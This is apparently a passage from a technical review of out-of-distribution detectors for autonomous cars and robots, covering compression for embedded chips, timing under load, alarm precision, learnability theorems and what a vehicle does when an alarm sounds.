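The 2021 encoder uses leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The Coral chip doesn't support it, so Yuhas and colleagues switched to ordinary ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and the change destroyed the disentanglement.

The encoder outputs ln σ², the logarithm of each latent variable's variance. If it can't output negative numbers, σ² can't be less than 1. Informative latent variables need small variances, so the encoder could no longer record information precisely.

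The solution was to have the encoder output σ² itself, which is never negative anyway. The mutual information gap then rose above that of the original network. Only someone who checked the latent variables would have known that this repair was necessary, because the program would have run on the chip without any error message.

### Fewer weights

*Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* examines three ways to shrink a β-VAE detector for a similar robot with a Jetson Nano. The paper treats images with low or medium brightness as familiar and very bright ones as OOD. Before compression, the detector had an AUROC of 0.852. It caught 95.5 percent of the OOD images but also flagged 25 percent of the familiar ones. A robot that slowed down at every alarm would therefore do so for a quarter of its ordinary driving. Compression that preserves the detector's performance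 also keeps these false alarms.

The team first compared three kinds of 8-bit quantisation. Dynamic quantisation calculates the scale for the activations for each image, static quantisation fixes it in advance using sample images, and quantisation-aware training applies the rounding while the network learns.

| Quantisation | Weights | Activations | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 18.3 MB | 90.6 MB | 90.4 ms |
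| Static | 17.8 MB | 40.5 MB | 56.1 ms |
| Quantisation-aware training | 17.8 MB | 40.5 MB | 57.5 ms |

The activations take up more memory than the weights in all three cases, so counting only the weights would understate the memory needed. Quantisation-aware training gave the highest AUROC of the three, higher than that of the uncompressed network.

The paper's introduction reports a 38 percent reduction in execution time for this detector. That is also the difference between dynamic and static quantisation in the table. No execution time is given for the uncompressed network, so the saving over the original detector may be larger or smaller.

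Pruning removes the weights that contribute least, usually by setting the smallest ones to zero. The VAE's loss stayed the same until about 60 percent of the weights were removed, but the AUROC dropped sharply after about 50 percent, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have pruned too far. Scattered zeros also don't make a network faster by themselves, because an ordinary program still multiplies by them.

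Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Removing a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, cut the network from 17 million weights to 7 million. Removing a convolutional layer, which looks for local patterns in the image, left 400,000 weights, or 1.6 megabytes. The 7-million-weight student was a better detector than the 400,000-weight one.

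The researchers then combined the methods into a procedure for choosing the student. It prunes half the weights, removes the layer with the largest share of zeros, trains the student, and repeats until accuracy falls below a set limit. They tried this on the optical-flow detector, which looks for unfamiliar motion, and cut its running time by 20 percent on the GPU and 28 percent on the CPU while keeping its AUROC within 5 percent of the original.

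That detector still worked after heavy compression because it needs only a difference in KL between familiar and OOD images. If compression raises the KL of both by similar amounts, the ranking holds. When 90 percent of the weights were zero, the KL of all images collapsed and the detector stopped working.

The procedure has to measure accuracy at every step, so it needs example OOD images during design. It can confirm that a compressed detector still recognises strong light or added rain, but the detector could lose its ability to recognise conditions missing from the examples without anyone noticing.

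### Shrinking an encoder while keeping rain and town apart

A student network can imitate its teacher well on average and still mix up factors that the teacher kept apart. Rahiminasab and colleagues tried to prevent this in their 2025 paper on a distilled encoder. Their teacher was the encoder of the logic-trained VAE, which has one latent variable for rain and another for the town.

The student has the same layers as the teacher, with fewer units in each. It is trained mainly to produce the same latent distributions as the teacher. For each latent variable, training averages the KL divergence from teacher to student and the KL divergence from student to teacher.

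Training also has to satisfy two constraints for each factor. Both use a measure of how well the student fits the teacher on a single image. If a is a value drawn from the teacher's distribution for a latent variable, and the student's distribution has mean μ and variance σ², the fit is

I = −½ [ln σ² + (a − μ)²/σ²].

The adaptability constraint requires the fit in the rain variable to be the same for two images that differ only in rain. Suppose the teacher's value is 1 in light rain and 3 in moderate rain, and the student's variance is always 0.1.

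| Student's means in light and moderate rain | Fit in light rain | Fit in moderate rain | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Satisfied |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.15 | −3.85 | Violated |
| 2.0 and 2.0 | −3.85 | −3.85 | Satisfied |

The last student doesn't respond to rain at all, but it satisfies the "adaptability" constraint because it is equally wrong both times. Only the main objective penalises it, so the constraint doesn't by itself ensure that a student adapts.

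The isolation constraint compares the rain variable with the other 29. When only the rain changes, the fit in the other variables must change, on average, by as much as the fit in the rain variable. If both constraints hold exactly, a change in rain does not affect the quality of the imitation anywhere. In practice, training allows small violations and increases a constraint's weight while its violation is too large.

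Rahiminasab and colleagues timed the encoders on the CPU of a Jetson Nano, because another network might need the GPU. The student in the table has half as many units per layer as the teacher.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stored numbers | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Average time per image | 131.8 ms | 54.3 ms |
| AUROC, rain | 0.97 | about 0.86 |
| AUROC, town | 0.88 | about 0.80 |

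(Halving the units saves more than half the weights, because the number of weights between two layers is the product of their sizes.)

The teacher was too slow even for a camera that delivers ten images a second. The student could handle 13 a second if it had the processor to itself, but not 20.

The loss of accuracy is larger than the paper's wording suggests. For rain, the teacher ranks a random OOD image below a random familiar one 3 percent of the time, and the student does so 14 percent of the time. Most of the loss appeared as soon as compression began, and the AUROC for rain then stayed fairly stable until 70 percent of the units had been removed. This suggests that much of the loss comes from distillation rather than the smaller size. Training a student as large as the teacher would help test this.

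### What the Rademacher bounds cover

The paper also promises "Rademacher guarantees", which are limits on the student's training losses, not on how often it misses heavy rain. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a family of networks can fit random noise. The more easily the family fits noise, the less a low loss on the training images indicates about the loss on new ones.

For the main objective, the bound has the form

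expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + (B + 2κωm) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the number of training images, R is the Rademacher complexity, B is the largest possible loss, and κ limits how quickly the loss can change. The remaining quantity, ω, limits how much the teacher's output could change if someone replaced one of its training images. Similar bounds apply to the two constraints.

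"Expected loss" means the average over new images from the same distribution as the training images. OOD images come from a different distribution by definition, so the bound doesn't cover them. A student could match its teacher almost perfectly in light and moderate rain and differ from it completely in heavy rain without violating the bound. Even a student that matched its teacher on every image would still miss whatever the teacher misses.

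The experiment illustrates the gap. The student with half the units satisfied the constraints and still lost 11 points of AUROC for rain.

The bound also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It treats the training images as independent, but images from one drive resemble each other. The term with ω also grows with the number of images unless ω shrinks faster than 1/√m. Rahiminasab and colleagues assume that a properly trained teacher is insensitive enough to single images, but they acknowledge that some of the other gaps in their analysis are impossible to calculate in practice. The theory gives a reason to expect that imitation will carry over to new images of familiar kinds, but any claim about missed detections has to be based on tests.

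### Computers with less than a megabyte of memory

A Jetson Nano is large compared with a microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs a single sensor or motor. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) gives typical limits for a microcontroller of 256 to 512 kilobytes of memory and about 1 megabyte of storage. At 8 bits, the 400,000-weight student would fit in storage, but its activations for a camera image could easily exceed the available memory.

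The detector in *VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) monitors a spiking neural network without using a second network. The monitored network finds cars and pedestrians using an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs in an internal value called the membrane potential and sends a pulse when this value passes a threshold. The detector computes statistics of the membrane potentials and raises an alarm when they differ from those on clean data.

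A reduced version of the detector for microcontrollers samples only 16 of the 704 channels and needs 57 kilobytes of memory. It must process each frame within 50 milliseconds. On four boards with Cortex-M4F processors, the longest time in 330 measurements ranged from 10.8 to 19.5 milliseconds, depending on the board. A board with a Cortex-M3, which has no floating-point hardware, took up to 247 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit.

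These times exclude running the spiking network and collecting its membrane potentials, so they don't show that the whole system fits on such a chip. The detector also averages its scores over 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds, which makes it better suited to detecting a slowly failing sensor than a sudden danger.

The loss of accuracy from compression is easy to underestimate. For the most severe sensor faults, the average AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.831. But at the second-highest severity, the AUROC for detecting dead areas of the image fell from 0.984 to 0.505, which is about chance, so the compressed detector could detect only the worst cases of this fault.

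Published times for microcontrollers often leave out part of the work. In *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026), another computer prepares the inputs, so the reported time, a median of 21 runs, excludes that step. *TCUQ* (2025), which describes a monitor for uncertain predictions, reports the full time per inference, but with interrupts switched off so that other tasks can't delay it. Both choices make the results easier to reproduce but less representative of a device in normal use.

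### Average times and late results

The average running time can meet a deadline even when many individual runs miss it. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the same image classifier on the CPU and on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a much newer board, while other programs kept the computer busy. Each result was due within 100 milliseconds.

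| Other work on the computer | Processor, average | Processor, 99th percentile | GPU, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Processor 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Processor 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Processor, memory, radio and disk | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms | 10.6 ms |

When the processor was only a quarter busy, results took a third of the deadline on average, but at least one in 100 was late. At ten images a second, that is about one late result every ten seconds. The classifier's answers hardly changed under load, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the late results.

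The GPU was far steadier, but the perception network will usually have priority on it, so a detector is likely to run on the CPU, as in the test of the distilled encoder. The CPU can also be much slower. *RAMS* (2026) reports times of 3.4 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin with software that uses the GPU and 127.5 milliseconds with software that uses only the CPU.

Sometimes few runs take close to the average time. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, found that a network took 171 milliseconds on average on an otherwise idle processor, but individual times clustered near 80, between 120 and 160, and between 190 and 220 milliseconds, with a maximum of 250. In the table, a network of the same type took 14.5 milliseconds on a closely related board. The cause of the twelvefold difference is unclear, but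 the difference is a good reason to measure on the exact machine and software that will be used.

*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that reserving a processor core for one program had limited benefit, because work on other cores still caused delays. Letting the GPU fetch each new image without waiting for the processor reduced the variation in timing by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, although contention for memory could still slow it down.

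The longest observed time doesn't guarantee that a detector will meet a strict deadline, because a later run may take longer. Engineers of safety-critical software therefore try to calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper limit that holds for every possible run. None of the detectors described here comes with such a limit.

One late result would do little harm to a detector that needs about a dozen unfamiliar images before it raises an alarm, but a lasting slowdown would be much worse. The mixed load in Swami's test made the processor about seven times slower. If the distilled encoder slowed down by the same factor, it would need almost 400 milliseconds per image, as long as the 2021 detector with all 30 latent variables. Crowded or confusing streets may also give the car's other programs more to compute, so the detector could be slowest when the car most needs it. The 2022 robot study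 assumed that no other program was competing for the Jetson, and the distilled encoder's test only ran it on 1,000 stored images. Repeating both tests with a perception network running alongside would be fairly easy and would give engineers much more useful numbers.

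## How far can an alarm, or its absence, be trusted?

A detector can meet every deadline and still raise mostly false flags. At 13 images a second, a camera delivers 46,800 images an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar images, an hour of ordinary driving produces 468 false flags, about one every eight seconds.

### Why most flags are false when unfamiliar images are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls sharply when OOD images are rare. The uncompressed robot detector in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* flagged 95.5 percent of OOD images and 25 percent of familiar ones. If a detector with those rates processed 100,000 images, and one in 1,000 was OOD, it would flag about 96 OOD images and 24,975 familiar ones. About 0.4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

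| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 95.5 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Familiar images | 24,975 | 74,925 | 99,900 |

Only 95.5 of about 25,070 flags, or 0.4 percent, are justified. An OOD image is 0.955 / 0.25 = 3.8 times as likely to be flagged as a familiar one, so a flag raises the odds that an image is OOD from 1:999 to about 1:261. For half the flags to be justified, the false positive rate would have to fall from 25 percent to about 0.1 percent.

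The absence of a flag is easier to trust. Only 4.5 of the 74,930 unflagged images are OOD, or about one in 16,700. But that rate is low largely because OOD images are assumed to be rare. If half the images on a drive were OOD, about one in 18 unflagged images would be OOD.

A rate of one in 1,000 is an average over very different drives. A car may go for weeks without meeting unfamiliar weather and then spend an hour in it. Other information can therefore make a flag much more believable. If the wipers are running at full speed, and in such weather one image in ten is OOD, then 30 percent of the flags are justified instead of 0.4 percent.

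### How smoothing changes the sums

Requiring several flags before an alarm can help a lot if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose the alarm needs at least eight flags in ten consecutive images, and OOD images come in long stretches, so that one in 1,000 ten-image groups is OOD.

| Rule | OOD cases caught | Familiar cases flagged | Justified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 95.5% | 25% | 0.4% |
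| Eight flags in ten images | 99.1% | 0.04% | 70% |

With a false positive rate of 1 percent, false alarms would practically disappear under this rule.

But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the detector will probably flag all ten or none, and 25 percent of familiar groups will still cause an alarm. The 468 false flags an hour could also come in 36 bursts of 13 images, each caused by one odd building or shadow. Every burst would satisfy the rule, causing a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

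The robot's detector already accumulated its scores over time, and its developers reported its AUROC for the best smoothing setting. The 25 percent therefore probably already includes the effect of smoothing, and smoothing the scores again might not reduce it much.

### Can a detector learn this from familiar images alone?

More training data may not solve the problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a method trained only on in-distribution examples approaches the best possible results as the number of examples grows. The method has to succeed for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions in some collection, because nobody knows in advance which OOD images will turn up.

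Leaving aside the object classes, let R_in be a detector's error rate on familiar images and R_out its error rate on OOD images. If a share α of all images is OOD, the overall error rate, or risk, is

R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out.

For a given detector, this is a straight line in α. Detection can only be learnable if the lowest achievable risk is a straight line too:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out.

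To see why, take the extreme case where the familiar and OOD distributions are identical. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of α, and one that flags everything has a risk of 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, so as α goes from 0 to 1, the lowest possible risk rises to 0.5 and then falls. The learner never receives an OOD image and doesn't know α, so it has to choose one detector for every α. That detector's risk is a straight line in α, so it can't match the lowest possible risk everywhere, however many familiar images the learner has.

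Partial overlap between the distributions can cause the same problem. Fang and colleagues proved that if the collection includes every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable with any family of detectors that can both accept and flag images. They also found that detection is often not learnable even when the distributions never overlap. An image unlike any training example may be OOD, or it may come from the training distribution but be of a kind the sample missed.

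Their positive results need extra conditions. For neural networks and non-overlapping distributions, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this gives little reassurance because the number of possible 224-by-224-pixel colour images has more than 360,000 digits.

A more useful condition is that every OOD image is at least some fixed distance τ from every familiar one. Detection is then learnable with a suitable family of detectors. Fang and colleagues call this far-OOD detection, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all situations. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), also proves impossibility results for the area under the ROC curve, so a badly chosen threshold is not the only obstacle.

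Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the number of training examples depend on the unknown distribution instead of fixing it in advance. Detection is still impossible in general for distributions that merely don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. It becomes possible when a gap of τ separates the distributions. The detector then accepts an image if it lies within τ of a training example and flags everything else.

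Rain has no such gap because it increases continuously. An image with 50.1 percent rain is OOD under the definition used by Ramakrishna and colleagues, but it is almost identical to a familiar image with 50 percent. The far-OOD guarantee therefore doesn't apply at the edge of the training range, though missing such an image would hardly matter to the driver.

Another result of Garov and Chaudhuri applies better to rain. Detection is learnable if the familiar data has a continuous density and the familiar region is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. A range of rain levels combined with a range of brightness levels forms a rectangle, which is convex, so a reasoner that measured both factors perfectly would have good theoretical support.

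For raw pixels, however, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in this sense. A detector that accepted only points between its training examples would therefore flag nearly everything.

These theorems show that no detector can be guaranteed to work for every unknown condition, though one may still detect rain well. An engineer therefore has to specify the conditions a detector is meant for and test it on them.

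### Foreign images that look more likely than familiar ones

A VAE is a generative model, which means it models how the training images are distributed. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that flagging images to which such a model gives a low probability density can fail completely.

They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for each image, and measured that density in bits per dimension, which is its negative base-2 logarithm divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

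| Training images | Familiar test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each house-number photograph contains 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A density threshold would flag the animals and vehicles before the house numbers. VAEs and PixelCNN, two other kinds of generative model, had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

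Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the averages and variances of the images. Images that vary little can fall in the middle of the region the model has learned, where the density is highest. Samples can be rare even at the highest density. With 30 independent standard normal variables, almost no draws land near the point where all are zero, although the density there is about three million times the density at a typical draw.

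The β-VAE detector could have a similar weakness, because its KL score is lowest near the same point. This would fit its poor results in fog. But the detector doesn't use the density of the whole image, so the results of Nalisnick and colleagues don't show that KL scores fail in general.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation. Whether an image x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar), and a model of familiar images estimates only the denominator. If an image is rare among familiar images but even rarer among OOD ones, its low density under that model misleadingly suggests that it is OOD.

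They illustrate this with familiar data drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean at an enormous negative number describes the familiar data terribly, but it reaches 0.92 because it ranks larger values as more unusual, and OOD values tend to be larger.

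Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real image features. They fitted Gaussian distributions to features from an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariances with a trivial one, and detection improved steadily. A better VAE therefore isn't necessarily a better detector, which is consistent with the compression experiments, where the VAE's loss predicted its AUROC poorly.

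### An unfamiliar image may be harmless and a familiar one fatal

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a perception network's mistakes, because the network can also be wrong on in-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a monitor should flag inputs outside this scope, an approach they call out-of-model-scope detection. Such a monitor should let an OOD image pass if the network handles it correctly.

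They show how brightening images affects a CIFAR-10 classifier that is 93.7 percent accurate on normal images. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracy figures and assume that half the test images are normal, half are brightened, and a perfect OOD detector flags exactly the brightened half.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors caught | Flags that stop an error |
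|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four in five flags are on correct answers, and the detector still misses a quarter of the errors. The table also shows how arbitrary the OOD boundary is, since the detector's score depends on whether images at a factor of 2 count as OOD.

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect OOD detectors in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 OOD test sets with two kinds of network. The sets contained unknown classes, altered conditions such as blur and brightness, or deliberate attacks. With unknown classes, every flag was justified because the network had no correct answer to give. But in most of these scenarios, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. With altered conditions and attacks, it missed a larger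 share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The same study also compared six real detectors. Their ranking by OOD detection differed from their ranking by errors caught, so an engineer who relied on OOD scores could choose the wrong one. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the features of the training images and flags anything outside it. It was clearly the most cautious when judged by errors, but not when judged by OOD detection. Building the box without misclassified training images raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, whatever their cause.

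This is the right standard if the aim is to prevent accidents, and it is easy to apply to a labelled test set. For a steering network, whose output is never exactly right, someone must also decide how many degrees of error count as a failure. Ramakrishna and colleagues scored their detector on whether conditions had left the training range, so their F1 of 97 percent doesn't measure what share of steering errors the detector would catch.

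### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues make a different objection, mainly to detectors that reuse a classifier's features or scores. A network can learn to distinguish cars from trucks without learning what sets a dog apart from both. It may represent the dog by the few properties that separate cars from trucks, and then confidently classify it as a truck.

One experiment used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as out-of-distribution inputs to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped.

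To find the limits of such features, they trained a classifier on familiar examples and on OOD examples, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not completely separate the hardest OOD images from familiar ones. With features from the largest network tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC fell more than 5 points short of perfect. Existing detectors did much worse, largely because they also used features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and OOD images. Using OOD examples to choose the best features improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average, but features chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

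Networks can also give uncertain class scores for familiar images, which makes detectors based on those scores less reliable. For example, an ImageNet photograph that contains several kinds of object has several defensible labels, and class scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and several OOD datasets, detectors based on class scores missed over 60 percent of OOD images on average, at thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar ones.

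That 2025 result is far worse than the 18.4 percent missed by the best network in Müller and Hein's tests the same year. The figures come from different networks, methods and OOD images, and the first is an average while the second is a best case. Quoting either as the error rate of current OOD detectors would be unwise.

The objection applies less directly to the β-VAE, which learns to reconstruct the whole image and so may encode features that a classifier would ignore. But its detector uses only the latent variables chosen for rain and brightness, so it can also miss other changes in the image.

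Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide whether to detect a change or cope with it. If heavier rain makes a steering network fail, adding heavy rain to its training images may be better than building an alarm for it. This is sensible for foreseeable conditions such as rain, but it can't prepare a network for conditions nobody has thought of.

### Predicting the collision directly

A monitor could also predict whether the machine is about to do something dangerous, regardless of whether the images are unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simulation in which a small neural network balanced a pole on a moving cart. The team changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up,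 so an OOD alarm would often have been correct but useless as a warning of danger.

The monitor uses a vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five. It then computes a safety value by subtracting a required distance, such as 0.3 metres, from the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle. A negative value means the vehicle is predicted to come closer to an obstacle than the required distance.

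Predictions can be wrong, so the monitor raises an alarm unless the safety value exceeds a margin C. The margin is set from recent prediction errors, using a target failure rate δ of 10 percent. After each step, the monitor adjusts its working failure rate:

δ_new = δ_old + 0.005 × (0.1 − e),

where e is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. A failure lowers δ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one failure, so over a long period the margin is too small about 10 percent of the time, even if conditions keep changing. The monitor also saves situations it predicted badly and trains additional predictors on them.

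The team tested it in simulation on a model car with a laser scanner in a square of hallways, and on a race car among other vehicles. Each cell below gives the share of violations predicted, then the share of alarms that were justified.

| Monitor | Five laser rays missing | Noisy laser | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
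| Adaptive margin | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The complete monitor caught nearly all violations and usually gave almost the full five steps of warning. But its results with missing laser rays depended on retraining with data from that same kind of fault. The middle row is a better guide to how the monitor would perform the first time a car lost five rays. In that row, it missed 44 percent of violations.

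The guarantee also allows the margin to be too small about 20 percent of the time over a run of 200 steps, the longest in the hallway test. Because it limits only the average, all of those failures could occur just before a crash.

Lin and colleagues assume error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles, which is the biggest limitation for a camera-based car. In the emergency braking experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, rain caused an error of almost 11 metres in the estimated distance. A safety monitor that used this estimate would have had the same error as the braking system. Lin and colleagues did not compare their monitor with an OOD detector, so their experiments don't show which would give the better warning when the sensor data are misleading.

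### The case for keeping an OOD detector

The best evidence for OOD detection comes from an experiment that scored it by errors caught, as Guérin recommends. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with Guérin among them, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They gave it three monitors:

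- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for which the system was designed.
- An OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- An error monitor checks whether the runway network's internal features resemble those behind its correct detections.

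On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made an error in 20.2 percent. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Correct results rejected | Rejections that stop an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

These figures support the critics. Rejecting images at random would stop 20 percent of the errors, so the OOD monitor was barely better than chance. Together, the three monitors stopped about half the errors but needlessly rejected almost a third of all images.

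The picture changed when the team corrupted the images. The table shows four of the 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Errors stopped by OOD monitor | Errors stopped by error monitor | Images rejected by OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 100% | 12% | 99.8% |
| Medium defocus | 42.1% | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 96% | 27% | 95% |
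| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 16% | 16% | 19% |

The error monitor did worst where it was most needed, probably because it relies on features from the network that the corruption disrupted. The OOD monitor doesn't use that network, and its four measurements are very simple, which matters on a small computer.

The monitor's high scores should be read with care, because rejecting every image would also stop every error. This monitor rejected only 19 percent of ordinary images and nearly all the noisy or defocused ones, so it did detect the change in conditions, but it couldn't identify which images would cause an error. In heavy fog, it rejected almost every image even though the network was still right 71 percent of the time. It also missed the frosted-glass blur, which nearly doubled the error rate.

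Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a failing camera, but less so for fog at an airport where it is common. They conclude that their monitors currently reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

An error monitor is therefore better at picking out individual mistakes in normal conditions, while an OOD detector is better at detecting when a whole stretch of images has become unreliable. A driver needs the second kind of warning in rain that lasts for minutes.

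### Problems with the test sets

Most published scores come from OOD images that the detector's designers chose, often showing conditions they had in mind while building it. The procedure for compressing the robot's detector, for example, relies on such images at every step.

Li and colleagues tested how far knowledge of some outliers carries over to others. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was trained to recognise. A fairer test would hide at least one whole type of condition from the designers until the end.

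Training on known outliers can even make a network less accurate. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outliers. It became better at detecting most unknown classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in altered conditions fell by more than 10 percent.

Rain and brightness tests often use artificial images, which may differ from real ones. According to Guérin and colleagues, most studies of changed conditions create OOD images by altering ordinary ones. Cai and Koutsoukos used a simulator, which gives exact control over the rain, but simulated rain may lack drops on the lens, spray from lorries and the smear left by a wiper. A detector could also learn to recognise how the simulator draws rain. Dario and colleagues had real runway footage but left it out because their network was trained only on synthetic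 images.

Tests on real images can also mislead. One study that Guérin and colleagues describe took its rainy and snowy scenes from YouTube. If those scenes differ from the sunny ones in camera or video compression as well as weather, a detector could score well without responding to the weather.

Familiar and OOD test sets can also overlap. A photograph collected as an example of an unknown class may have a familiar object in the background, so flagging it is arguably a mistake. One ImageNet test set includes only images that two people checked and both considered OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that this selects images that are clear to people, which may not be the ones difficult for a network.

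Overlap between training and test images also makes a detector look better than it is. Dario and colleagues noticed that images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would leak information between the two sets, so they kept all images of each runway in the same set. The 2021 β-VAE detector had this kind of overlap, because its calibration images came from the same eight scenes as its training images.

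None of these tests covers deliberate attempts to fool the detector, either. An attacker may be able to alter what the camera records so that it misleads the perception network without looking unfamiliar to the detector.

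## What should the machine do when the alarm sounds?

An OOD alarm makes a car safer only if the car's response is safer than continuing to rely on its perception network. Stopping can create a new danger, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. The main practical reason to find the cause of an alarm is that the best response may depend on it.

### Different causes may call for different responses

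Rahiminasab and colleagues consider a driving network trained only in cities and in dry weather, so both rural roads and rain are OOD. On a rural road whose hazards nobody has analysed, they would return control to the human driver. In rain, they would switch to a more conservative network that allows for reduced grip, if that is less risky than handing over to a driver who isn't paying attention. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that in heavy rain the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser light) instead of the camera.

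In their 2021 experiment, every alarm handed control to CARLA's autopilot, whatever the cause. Because the autopilot did not rely on the camera, this was the best response to every alarm, and knowing the cause could not have helped.

Some conditions harm performance more than others. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested driving networks in a simulator built from recorded drives. Moving from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, each reduced performance by about 31 percent, while moderate rain reduced it by about 7 percent. A car might therefore only need to slow down a little in moderate rain, but hand over control at nightfall. But the effects of combined changes didn't simply add up. Some pairs partly cancelled out, while changes of season and time of day were especially harmful together, so a fixed response for each factor might not be enough.

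No published study up to December 2026 appears to have measured whether driving or flying is safer when the response to an alarm depends on its cause. This would be fairly easy to test in a simulator. Two cars with the same detector would drive the same routes, one responding to every alarm in the same way and the other responding according to the cause. The researchers would count each car's collisions and unnecessary stops.

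Acting on the wrong cause could also be worse than not knowing it. Suppose a cautious stop causes 10 units of delay and risk, the right specific response causes 2, and the wrong one causes 50. Choosing a response by cause is then better on average than stopping only if the reasoners are right more than 83 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the β-VAE system's score of 46 percent on the new road would be well below that threshold.

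### Handing over to a simpler controller

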